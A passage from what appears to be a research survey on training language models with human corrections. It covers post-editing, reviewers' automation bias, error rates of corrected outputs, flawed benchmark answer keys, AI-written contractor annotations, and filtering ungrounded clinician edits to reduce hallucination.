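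However, random marks achieved 0.5 of the 1.2-point improvement in TER, so part of the gain needed no human judgement. The researchers also reduced each correction to a single number, the share of words that the person had edited, and used it to give every word of the draft the same weight. This worked exactly as well as the full corrected text on all three measures. We therefore can't learn much from this experiment about how much the corrector's actual words help. Scoring against a reference may also understate their value, because a model loses points for learning a corrector's good but different wording. In a small human evaluation, raters found 65.2% of translations at least as good as the original system's after training on corrections, and 64% after training on marks, so about a third became worse with either method.

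The $+0.5$ for every unmarked word assumes that people approve of whatever they don't mark. Sporring argues against this assumption for images, and the argument carries over to text. A person may not have looked at an unmarked part, or may have looked and missed the error. If people mark only real errors, then

$$P(\text{marked}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{marked} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

If people mark 10% of the words as wrong, they may have caught every error, or 20% of the words may be wrong and they caught half. The marks look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes extra work: someone has to recheck a random sample of the unmarked text.

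Marks can also help without any training. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) hired three professional translators to mark errors in German translations of software documentation. They then gave a language model the marked draft and five similar sentences with their reference translations, and asked it to fix the errors. One draft translated "environment variable" as "Umweltvariable", which uses the German word for the natural environment. Following a similar example, the model changed it to "Umgebungsvariable".

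Marking an error helps most when the model wouldn't have found it by itself. Showing the marks to Llama 13B, a small model by today's standards, raised the share of marked words it changed from 7.3% to only 14.8%. In the sentences where it changed the most marked words, its fixes were correct 67% of the time with the marks and 32% without. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, changed 78% of the marked words when shown the marks and 77% when not, although the marks led it to change fewer of the other words.

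### Comments that a model turns into edits

A comment can explain how to fix a problem that a mark would only locate. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to comment on the most important shortcoming of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 then wrote five revised summaries based on the comment, and the same model picked the one that seemed to incorporate it best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. With this method, annotators don't have to write a good summary themselves, and the training target is a text that no person has written or edited.

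This only works if the model can follow the comment, which models at the time often failed to do. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on removing specified offensive words from a sentence. The largest got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%.

Scheurer and colleagues also timed their annotators. Choosing the better of two summaries took 61.5 seconds on average, writing a comment took 182.5 seconds, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds. So writing a comment was only 13 seconds, or 7%, faster than writing a summary. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long, and annotators probably spent most of the time working out what the summary should have included. A comment might save far more time on a long report.

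The researchers trained the models on 5,000 examples, then asked people to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. People preferred the model's summary 31.3% of the time when the model had trained on the revisions, 28.9% when it had trained on the annotators' own summaries, and 27.3% when it had trained on unrevised drafts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead of the model trained on revisions over the one trained on annotators' summaries could be chance. The revisions included the comment's main point only 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions by a model that hadn't seen the comment and 74% for the annotators' own summaries.

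A larger and more recent collection combines comments with human editing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited over 7,000 annotators for NVIDIA. Three to five people commented on each chatbot response in 50 to 250 words. An editor from a separate pool then revised the response using the three comments that agreed most, so one edit could involve six people. The researchers excluded from editing the responses that most commenters found perfect, since there was nothing to improve, and those that most found unhelpful, since they needed rewriting from scratch. That left 14,461 edited responses for training.

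At first, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. Paying editors therefore doesn't guarantee the edits one wants, and some of these tasks needed a second attempt.

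A model trained to imitate the good edits returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear problems. Human edits keep most of a response's opening words, so a model can get most tokens right by copying. Wang and colleagues stopped this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to prefer good edits over both bad edits and no edit.

They also tested whether the comments were worth collecting by training one editing model to use comments and another to work without them. On a benchmark of difficult questions, a chatbot scored 85.0 before editing, 86.4 after editing with comments and 84.5 after editing without them. On a benchmark of easier questions, editing without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The differences on the difficult questions are no larger than the margins of error, but it is plausible that comments help more on difficult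 questions, because the editing model may be able to find errors on easy ones without help.

### Repairing this output or improving the next one

A comment can also be useful more than once. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) used a model that writes plans for everyday goals, such as going to see an alligator. If the plan has someone driving to the zoo before getting into the car, the user can comment "Get in a car before driving". A second model turns the comment into a specific edit, and the system stores the comment to use on similar plans later. The second model produced exactly the right edit 38% of the time with a comment, compared with 3.5% without one. Reusing old comments on new plans improved results much less, by up to 7 percentage points in a controlled test.

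Sporring distinguishes two goals, repairing the current output and improving the model for later ones, and warns that success at one doesn't establish success at the other. Knowing whether a system changes its model's weights isn't enough to tell which goal it serves. BIFSeg, a segmentation system, retrains on a user's scribbles but only for the image at hand. MultiverSeg, another segmentation system, never changes its weights during a session but uses finished images as examples for the next ones.

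The tool that gives more accurate annotations may not give the better model. Five annotators outlined organoids, which are tiny lab-grown clumps of tissue, with two programs, a microscopy version of Segment Anything and Cellpose. Annotating took 0.7 seconds per object with either program. The outlines made with Cellpose were slightly more accurate, at 0.76 against 0.72, but on new images the Segment Anything model scored 0.51 and the Cellpose model scored 0.42. Five annotators are too few to establish that the ranking reverses.

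Several often-cited savings from correcting look less certain once one checks which goal they refer to and how effort was measured. RootPainter lets a biologist paint over a model's mistakes in photographs, for example of plant roots, while the model continues to train. Two of the paper's authors acted as annotators and spent equal time correcting and labelling images in full. On new images, the resulting models' measurements matched the true values with an $R^2$ of 0.80 after correcting and 0.75 after full labelling (1 would be a perfect match). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the annotators always did the correcting first, so this comparison, one of the few at equal human time, doesn't show that correcting is better.

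RootPainter3D applied the same idea to CT scans. One physician outlined 933 hearts by correcting a model that learned along the way. The last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. This comparison excludes the slower early cases, and the physician was also gaining experience. The timings leave out any pause of 20 seconds or more, so they may omit time spent studying a difficult scan.

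The savings for Cellpose 2.0 are larger, but they are measured in cells drawn by hand, not in time. One annotator, correcting a model that retrained after every image, had to draw 167 cells in one type of image and 158 in another, compared with 663 and 897 without corrections along the way. Much of the saving came from starting with a model already trained on other cells, since correcting a model trained from scratch required drawing 370 and 528 cells. The counts also exclude the effort of checking cells that the model had outlined correctly.

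Newer studies report times and occasionally money. Sporring reports that in a 2025 study by Shaeri and colleagues, twelve people needed 24 seconds per image with an interface that spreads corrections to similar images, 54 seconds with clicks and 95 seconds labelling pixels. In XpertLoop, a 2026 study of medical scans, correcting a trained model's outlines instead of drawing new ones saved up to 90% of a radiologist's time for kidneys and 48% for tumours. Excluding the cost of developing and running the system, the estimated saving for tumours was $5.63 per examination, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09.

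Labeling is sometimes faster with a model that doesn't learn from the annotators' corrections. In a study by Dendukuri and colleagues (2026), two trained annotators took 6.34 minutes to label each surgical video by hand, 3.56 minutes with a model that learned from their corrections, and 1.60 minutes with SAM2, a pretrained general segmentation model.

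## Errors that corrected outputs keep or add

Correcting drafts quickly is only worthwhile if the corrected outputs are good enough to train on. Correctors miss some errors and sometimes change things that were already right, so even careful correctors can produce a set of outputs with more errors than the drafts had.

Let $e$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong drafts that the corrector repairs, and $h$ the share of right drafts that the corrector spoils. The error rate of the corrected outputs is then

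$$e' = e(1-d) + (1-e)h.$$

The first term counts the errors that the corrector left in, and the second counts the errors that the corrector added. Correcting helps only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled outputs, which means that

$$e \times d > (1-e) \times h.$$

Suppose the corrector repairs 60% of wrong drafts ($d = 0.6$) and spoils 1% of right ones ($h = 0.01$). These values are invented for illustration. If 2% of 10,000 drafts are wrong, the corrector repairs 120 of the 200 wrong ones, leaves 80, and spoils 98 of the 9,800 right ones. That leaves 178 wrong outputs, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.78%. If only 1% of the drafts are wrong, the same corrector repairs 60, leaves 40, and spoils 99, so the error rate rises from 1% to 1.39%. With these values, correction raises the error rate whenever fewer than about 1.6% of the drafts are wrong.

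Rearranging the formula gives $e' = h + e(1-d-h)$. If $d + h \le 1$, the error rate of the corrected outputs is at least $h$, however good the drafts are. If a developer keeps improving the model but uses the same correctors, the drafts will eventually be more accurate than the corrected outputs.

This accounting weights all errors equally, though some are worse than others. A corrector who fixes a wrong dose in one note and adds a clumsy phrase to another has improved the notes overall, even though the number of faulty notes stays the same.

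### Errors that people leave in

Biro and colleagues measured something close to $d$ in a 2025 simulation, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty replies, so $d$ was about one third. Each faulty reply was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

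Reviewing the drafts probably still helped, because so many were faulty. With $e$ at 22% and $d$ at one third, the physicians would have had to add errors to almost one in ten good drafts to cancel out their repairs. But about 15% of the replies would still have contained an original error.

Correctors can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That implies a $d$ of at least 0.88. One possible reason for the difference is that a misheard word often makes no sense in context, while a language model's errors can read as smoothly as the rest of its text. According to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to notice that something is missing.

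Whether people catch an error also depends heavily on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from the companies' own reports. The researchers labelled each figure as an AI's, but they had chosen the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Participants rejected 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what counts as a company's emissions, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen.

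Anyone can catch a confused digit by comparing two numbers, but catching the last kind of error requires understanding the rules. These rates may also overstate $d$, because someone who rejects a wrong figure may not replace it with the right one. Everyone in the experiment worked with suggestions, so the results can't show how many errors people missed because a figure was already on the screen and how many they would have made anyway.

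### How a draft influences the person checking it

People correcting a draft are prone to two biases that psychologists distinguish, *automation bias* and *anchoring*, because they nearly always read the draft first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

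In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested the effect of showing people a model's labels, with a control group that didn't see them. The 410 participants labelled excerpts from community conversations, most of them about vaccination and health in New York, by choosing from a list of themes such as "Family & Friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as the human answer if at least three chose it.

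Without suggestions, the human answers included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the share rose to 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

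The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of human answers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right labels and not adding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the answers of people who hadn't seen its labels and 0.79 against the answers of people who had. The model and the excerpts were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the human answers moving towards the model's. One theme, basing the decision to get vaccinated on data, occurred 4 times in the unassisted answers and 19 times in the assisted ones. A researcher using the assisted answers would have concluded that the community cared much more about data.

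This task was subjective, so the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4 may sometimes have identified a theme that people had missed. But agreement between the annotators also rose, and all five agreed on 38% of GPT-4's labels when the screen highlighted them in advance, against 8% in the control group. Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that labels are reliable, but it is much weaker evidence when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

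Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts on questions that have right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may come from the help of right suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline, in which wrong AI advice reduced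 accuracy significantly below that baseline.

People who know about AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

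A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. Three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained errors. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So the control group made mistakes that physicians could avoid with some help, though the trial doesn't show how much each cue contributed.

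Evidence from routine medical work is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose consultations involved a chatbot with notes by physicians who worked without it. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers took as evidence against physicians directly adopting the chatbot's content. However, this comparison can't show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong suggestion. It also covered notes in general rather than edited model drafts, where the editor starts from the model's wording.

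In translation, a bad draft can lead to a bad corrected output. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how translators and experts in language technology corrected the output of three translation systems on specialised texts. The translators' corrected outputs tended to be worse when the draft was worse, but the technology experts produced good corrected outputs even from the weakest system's drafts. Automatic metrics showed very little improvement from draft to corrected output in either group, though these metrics can miss improvements that a reader would notice.

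In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) highlighted likely errors for 42 professional translators and found that the effectiveness of the highlights depended on the subject, the language and how fast the translator worked. Highlights made by people and highlights made by software differed only modestly in their effects.

### When most drafts are right

So far $d$ has been fixed, but it probably falls as drafts improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on how institutions can cope with reviewing AI output, draws on research on inspection and automation which found that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain. Suppose $d$ therefore drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while $h$ stays at 0.01. If 2% of drafts are wrong, correcting them raises the error rate to 2.38%, whereas with $d$ at 0.6 it lowered the rate to 1.78%.

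If doctors change fewer and fewer software-drafted notes, the software may be getting better or the doctors may have stopped reading closely. As with error marks, developers can't tell which from the corrections alone.

There is less research on $h$, the share of right outputs that people spoil. The translation students in Kreutzer and colleagues' study edited nearly every sentence, and each needless edit could introduce an error. In Beck and colleagues' study, one figure from a BlackBerry report was correct, but participants needed to know the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased energy to recognise this. Only 21% handled it correctly, so $h$ for this figure was 79%. A right answer is at risk when it looks wrong to someone who knows less than its author, and models that know more than their correctors will presumably give more such answers.

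Another difficulty is that $d$ and $h$ tend to rise and fall together. When Beck and colleagues required people to enter the correct value for every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but spoiled fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy barely changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). Similarly, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference.

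The sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and suspicion helps when most suggestions are wrong. For example, a hypothetical sceptic might repair 80% of wrong drafts and spoil 3% of right ones, while a more trusting corrector repairs 40% and spoils 0.5%. If four out of seven drafts are wrong, the sceptic leaves an error rate of 13% and the trusting corrector 35%. If only 1% are wrong, the sceptic leaves 3.2% and the trusting corrector 1.1%, both worse than the 1% that would remain if nobody changed the drafts. Telling correctors to be more suspicious is therefore good advice when most drafts are wrong, but it may add errors when nearly all are right.

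### Errors in references that people wrote themselves

References that people write from scratch avoid the draft's influence, but they also contain errors. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) scored human translations from a widely used test collection and the output of two translation models. They used automatic quality estimators, which compare a translation directly with the source sentence. The models often scored higher than the human references, particularly when translating into English, and some references left out information in the source. Xu and colleagues argued that imitating such references limits how good a model can become. Automatic scores can be wrong about individual translations, but readers can easily confirm an omission by comparing the two sentences.

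Answer keys are easier to audit, because an expert can work out whether the listed answer is right. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six physics benchmarks for AI models. Of the 308 errors the physicists found, only 19 were the model's. In 194 cases (63%), the question or its reference answer was defective. In the other 95, grading software had rejected a correct answer, for example because the model wrote a rope's tension as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ instead of the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

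For four of the collections, the physicists examined only questions that the model had supposedly failed, so the 63% doesn't mean that most physics questions are faulty. For CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they examined all 50 problems. They repaired 29 and removed one, so 60% had a defect, even though specialist researchers had written the problems.

Many of these defects were ambiguities. One question in another collection asked for the energy of a magnetic model without stating which of two conventions applied, though they give answers that differ by a factor of four. Someone who knows which convention the author intended would find nothing wrong with the reference answer, which may be how such questions get through review. But a model that chose the other convention would lose marks for correct physics. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for such scores can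 reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning, and they advise developers to expect some errors in their training data.

Answer keys for much easier material also contain errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on a high-school statistics exam and found that the official key was wrong for 2 of the exam's 25 multiple-choice questions. One of the two asks students to identify three sampling methods, and the key had two of them swapped. The developers of the language model *Jais 3* (2026) audited Arabic test collections by having three other models review suspicious questions. For about half of the questions the developers removed, at least two of the models judged the reference answer incorrect.

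Some of these errors have ordinary causes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that developers often copy labels from an older source without rechecking them, or label examples that have no single, stable best answer. Uncaught errors can spread to the next test collection or into training data.

Both *Beyond Accuracy* and *Jais 3* selected questions to recheck where strong models' answers disagreed with the key. This saves a lot of work, but it can't find a wrong key if the models make the same mistake. The *Jais 3* developers acknowledge that they miss defects in any question that all their selected models answer as the key says. The errors that remain in an audited key are therefore likely to be ones that models share, and an independent human reference would be most useful for finding them.

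### "Human" annotations written by AI

AI produces some of the annotations that developers pay people for. In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). OpenAI uses such contractors, more than ten thousand on some projects, to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, among other tasks. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

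Dismissing contractors for submitting AI-generated work removes only those who get caught. Reviewers have internal instructions not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead, looking for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. Contractors who reword the text a little and wait before submitting it may well go undetected. The developer then has a rating or criticism recorded as a person's but produced by a model, and a reference based on it is partly machine-written.

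This matters even if the chatbot's text is good. Developers pay for human judgement partly because people make different mistakes from models. If a contractor asks a chatbot to check a draft, and the chatbot gets the same fact wrong as the drafting model, then $d$ for that error is zero and the record still shows that a person approved the draft. A second contractor who consults the same chatbot will probably agree with the first, so collecting more opinions doesn't reveal the problem.

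Cox's report doesn't establish how common this is at OpenAI's contractors. Experts do it too. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. Annotators can also pass on a model's judgements without breaking any rules, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment by accepting the suggestions on the screen.

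Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. This contractor's preference pairs can't be relied on even to show which of two outputs the contractor thought was better.

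## Deciding which corrections to trust

Developers with thousands of corrections of mixed quality can choose which ones to train on. One way is to compare each change with the information the model received and undo the changes that this information doesn't support. This catches statements that may well be true but that the model couldn't have known. Another way is to put the same question to several people and work out from the pattern of answers whom to believe, which catches mistakes that one person makes and the others don't.

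### How training on missing facts leads a model to invent

A doctor may add to a note that a patient's knee is less swollen than last week, even though nobody mentioned this in the conversation. Suppose a developer trains on many such notes, and doctors write "less swollen" after 60% of similar conversations, "unchanged" after 30% and "more swollen" after 10%.

The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives the three findings probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perfectly trained model therefore picks a finding at random in these proportions and states it as fact. It is wrong 54% of the time, since $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$. If the software always picks the most probable finding, it writes "less swollen" for everybody and is wrong 40% of the time. Training on more notes doesn't help, because the finding isn't in the conversation. The model doesn't learn to leave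 the finding out either, because every doctor included one.

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described this mechanism for any model that imitates someone who knows more than it does. Write $h$ for what the person observed and the model didn't. The model learns

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x).$$

Drawing an output from the left-hand side is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing, with the same confidence, what a person who had observed $h$ would write. In theory, developers could fix this by giving the model everything the person knows, but Gao considers this impractical because so much of that information is implicit. Developers also get no warning when they leave something out, because the model guesses it.

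One made-up detail can lead a model to make up others, because it bases each word on the words before it. In a real doctor's note, "less swollen" is good evidence about the knee, and the doctor may go on to recommend continuing the treatment. A model that made up the improvement will tend to continue in the same way. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this problem, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence, and calls it "delusions". It also notes that the effect can be negligible if the input reveals enough of what the expert knew.

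### Sorting the edits in a note

Jeong and colleagues developed a way to remove such additions before training. They estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one, based on 30,000 patient encounters in over 50 medical specialties. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 of those at random and found that 80% were true cases, which gives an estimate of about 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). With a sample of 20, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 32% to 54%. The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out any notes in which the language model missed an unsupported edit.

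Discarding all these notes would waste the useful edits they contain, so the method works on *atomic edits*. An atomic edit is the smallest change a clinician makes with a single intention. If a clinician fixes a diagnosis and turns the paragraph into bullet points, those are two atomic edits, even if they affect the same sentence.

The researchers classify each edit in three ways. *Clinical* edits change the medical content, by correcting an error, adding something the draft left out, removing unnecessary detail, making a statement more specific or changing how certain it sounds. *Non-clinical* edits change only format or style. A clinical edit is *grounded* if the information given to the model supports it, and *ungrounded* otherwise. *Global* edits are ones most clinicians would make, while *personal* edits reflect the habits of one clinician or a small group.

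Suppose the doctor changes the aspirin draft to "Pt takes one aspirin daily and reports mild chest pain. Knee less swollen than last week." The patient did mention the mild pain in the conversation, but the dose is still wrong.

| Edit | Content | Support in the conversation | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" → "mild" | Clinical | Grounded | Global |
| Sentence about the knee added | Clinical | Ungrounded | Global |
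| "Patient" → "Pt" | Non-clinical | Not applicable | Personal |

In the experiments, the language model GPT-5.5 sorts the edits. It receives the draft, the corrected output and everything the drafting model received. For each edit, it copies the exact words that changed and assigns the tags. A filter then reverts the unwanted edits by deleting what the clinician added, restoring what they deleted, or putting back the words they replaced. GPT-5.5 also repairs any sentences that this breaks, although leaving out the repairs made little difference in a test with one model.

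The *Grounded* filter reverts ungrounded edits. In the example, it removes the sentence about the knee. The *Grounded + Global* filter also reverts personal edits, so "Pt" becomes "Patient" again. The wrong dose remains after both filters because the doctor never changed it and the method examines only edits. Someone would have to check the whole note against the conversation to catch it.

Reverting an addition is fairly safe, since the worst result is an incomplete note. Reverting a replacement is riskier. If the draft said the swelling was unchanged, and the doctor changed this to "less swollen" after the examination, the filter would restore a statement the doctor knew to be false. Deleting both versions would avoid this, but Jeong and colleagues put the draft's version back.

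### Training on raw and filtered edits

Real clinicians' edits aren't public, so the training experiments use simulated edits to discharge summaries, which describe what happened during a hospital stay. The researchers took 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) drafted summaries from the notes written before discharge. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for that patient, first in content and then in style. Every fact GPT-5.5 added was therefore supposed to come from a clinician, including facts missing from the earlier notes.

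Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable. But the simulated clinician rewrites far more than many real clinicians do. Qwen's drafts averaged 107 words before editing and 305 afterwards, while the doctors and scribes in Yao and colleagues' data changed about 6% of the tokens. GPT-5.5 classified about 60% of the edits to Llama's drafts as grounded, 28% as ungrounded and 11% as non-clinical.

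Fine-tuning on the raw corrected outputs made the models' summaries more like the clinicians'. MEDCON, a 0-to-1 score for how well the medical terms in two texts match, rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma, from 0.253 to 0.380 for Qwen and from 0.290 to 0.363 for Llama. For this comparison, the researchers removed any claims in the clinicians' summaries that the earlier notes didn't support, so the models couldn't score higher by guessing them.

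The summaries also became less faithful to the notes. Their accuracy, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma, from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama. Training on summaries clinicians had written themselves had the same two effects, so the editing itself wasn't the cause. The cause is that clinicians write down things the model can't know. A developer who measured only similarity to clinicians' summaries would have missed the drop in accuracy.

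To test whether ungrounded edits cause the loss, Jeong and colleagues reverted different shares of them, chosen at random, and retrained Qwen each time. In the table, "supported claims" is the average share of a summary's claims that the notes support.

| Training data for Qwen | MEDCON | Supported claims | Accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 90% | 3.4 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.9 |
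| 30% of ungrounded edits reverted | 0.382 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 50% reverted | 0.372 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 75% reverted | 0.376 | 83% | 2.7 |
| All reverted | 0.371 | 88% | 3.3 |

Reverting the ungrounded edits recovers nearly all the lost accuracy and barely lowers the MEDCON score, so those edits evidently contributed little to the useful part of the training. The filtered model's summaries are also twice as long as the untrained model's (220 words against 109), which leaves more room for unsupported claims.

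The case for also reverting personal edits is weaker. For Qwen and Llama, the stricter filter produced the most faithful summaries, but the *Grounded* filter alone produced summaries closer to the clinicians'. Some edits classed as personal were probably useful.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from the trained and untrained models for ten admissions, without knowing which was which. Three people made each comparison, and the majority decided which summary the notes supported better.

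| Training data | Better than untrained | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| *Grounded* filter | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| *Grounded + Global* filter | 5 | 1 | 4 |

With only ten admissions, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11% of the time, and a five-to-four split is no evidence either way. In three of the 30 comparisons, all three people gave different answers, which the researchers counted as a tie. Still, the result for raw edits is in the same direction as the automatic scores, which come from many more summaries.

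### How reliable the sorting is

All this relies on GPT-5.5 tagging the edits correctly. It agreed with the experts' majority on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases (75%). It matched clinicians' earlier judgements on whether an edit was grounded in 75% to 80% of 150 cases for each drafting model. It agreed with the experts on whether an edit was global or personal in only 13 of 25 cases (52%), about the same as chance, but the experts themselves were unanimous on only 64% of those edits. The researchers deliberately included many unusual combinations, such as non-clinical edits tagged as global, so the tags may be more accurate on ordinary edits.

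If about a fifth of the grounded and ungrounded tags are wrong, some invented facts will remain in the training data. Partial filtering helped even when only a random half of the ungrounded edits were reverted, which suggests that the remaining errors do limited damage. But the ungrounded edits that a language model wrongly accepts are probably the ones that sound most plausible given the notes, and training on these could do more harm than training on a random selection.

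GPT-5.5 also made the edits that it later tagged, which may have made the tagging easier. As a check, Jeong and colleagues repeated the tagging and filtering with another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two models agreed on whether to revert an edit 82% to 83% of the time with the *Grounded* filter, and 70% to 71% with the stricter one. Filtering with Claude still helped, but less. Qwen's share of supported claims reached 84%, compared with 88% when GPT-5.5 did the filtering, and its accuracy rating reached 2.9, compared with 3.3. Both models worked on edits that GPT-5.5 had simulated, so it is uncertain how well either would sort real clinicians' edits.

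### Facts missing from the model's memory

A model can also lack a fact when it has no documents and has to answer from memory. For example, if it never learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County, fine-tuning it to answer "Where is Benedict located?" correctly teaches it to state something it didn't know.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects PaLM 2, an older Google model. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

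The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. If the researchers stopped training early, before it had learned many of them, the unknown facts did almost no harm. With longer training, the model learned them too and got worse at answering other questions. The following equation describes its accuracy in percent quite well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

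$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. So each unknown fact learned does slightly more harm than a known one does good. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts, the model at first still answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. By the end of training, it answered only 55.8% of them.

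Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a habit of answering without knowing. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with the possibility that new facts interfere with similar facts already in the model. They taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If a habit of guessing were the cause, both should do similar harm, since the model knows nothing about either. But after training on a million of the made-up names, accuracy on facts about real places had dropped by 39 percentage points from its peak, while training on codes never caused a drop of more than 4 points.

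*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that the answers to newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. To limit the interference, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from a snapshot taken after one round of training on known facts. The penalty cut the loss in their main experiment from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

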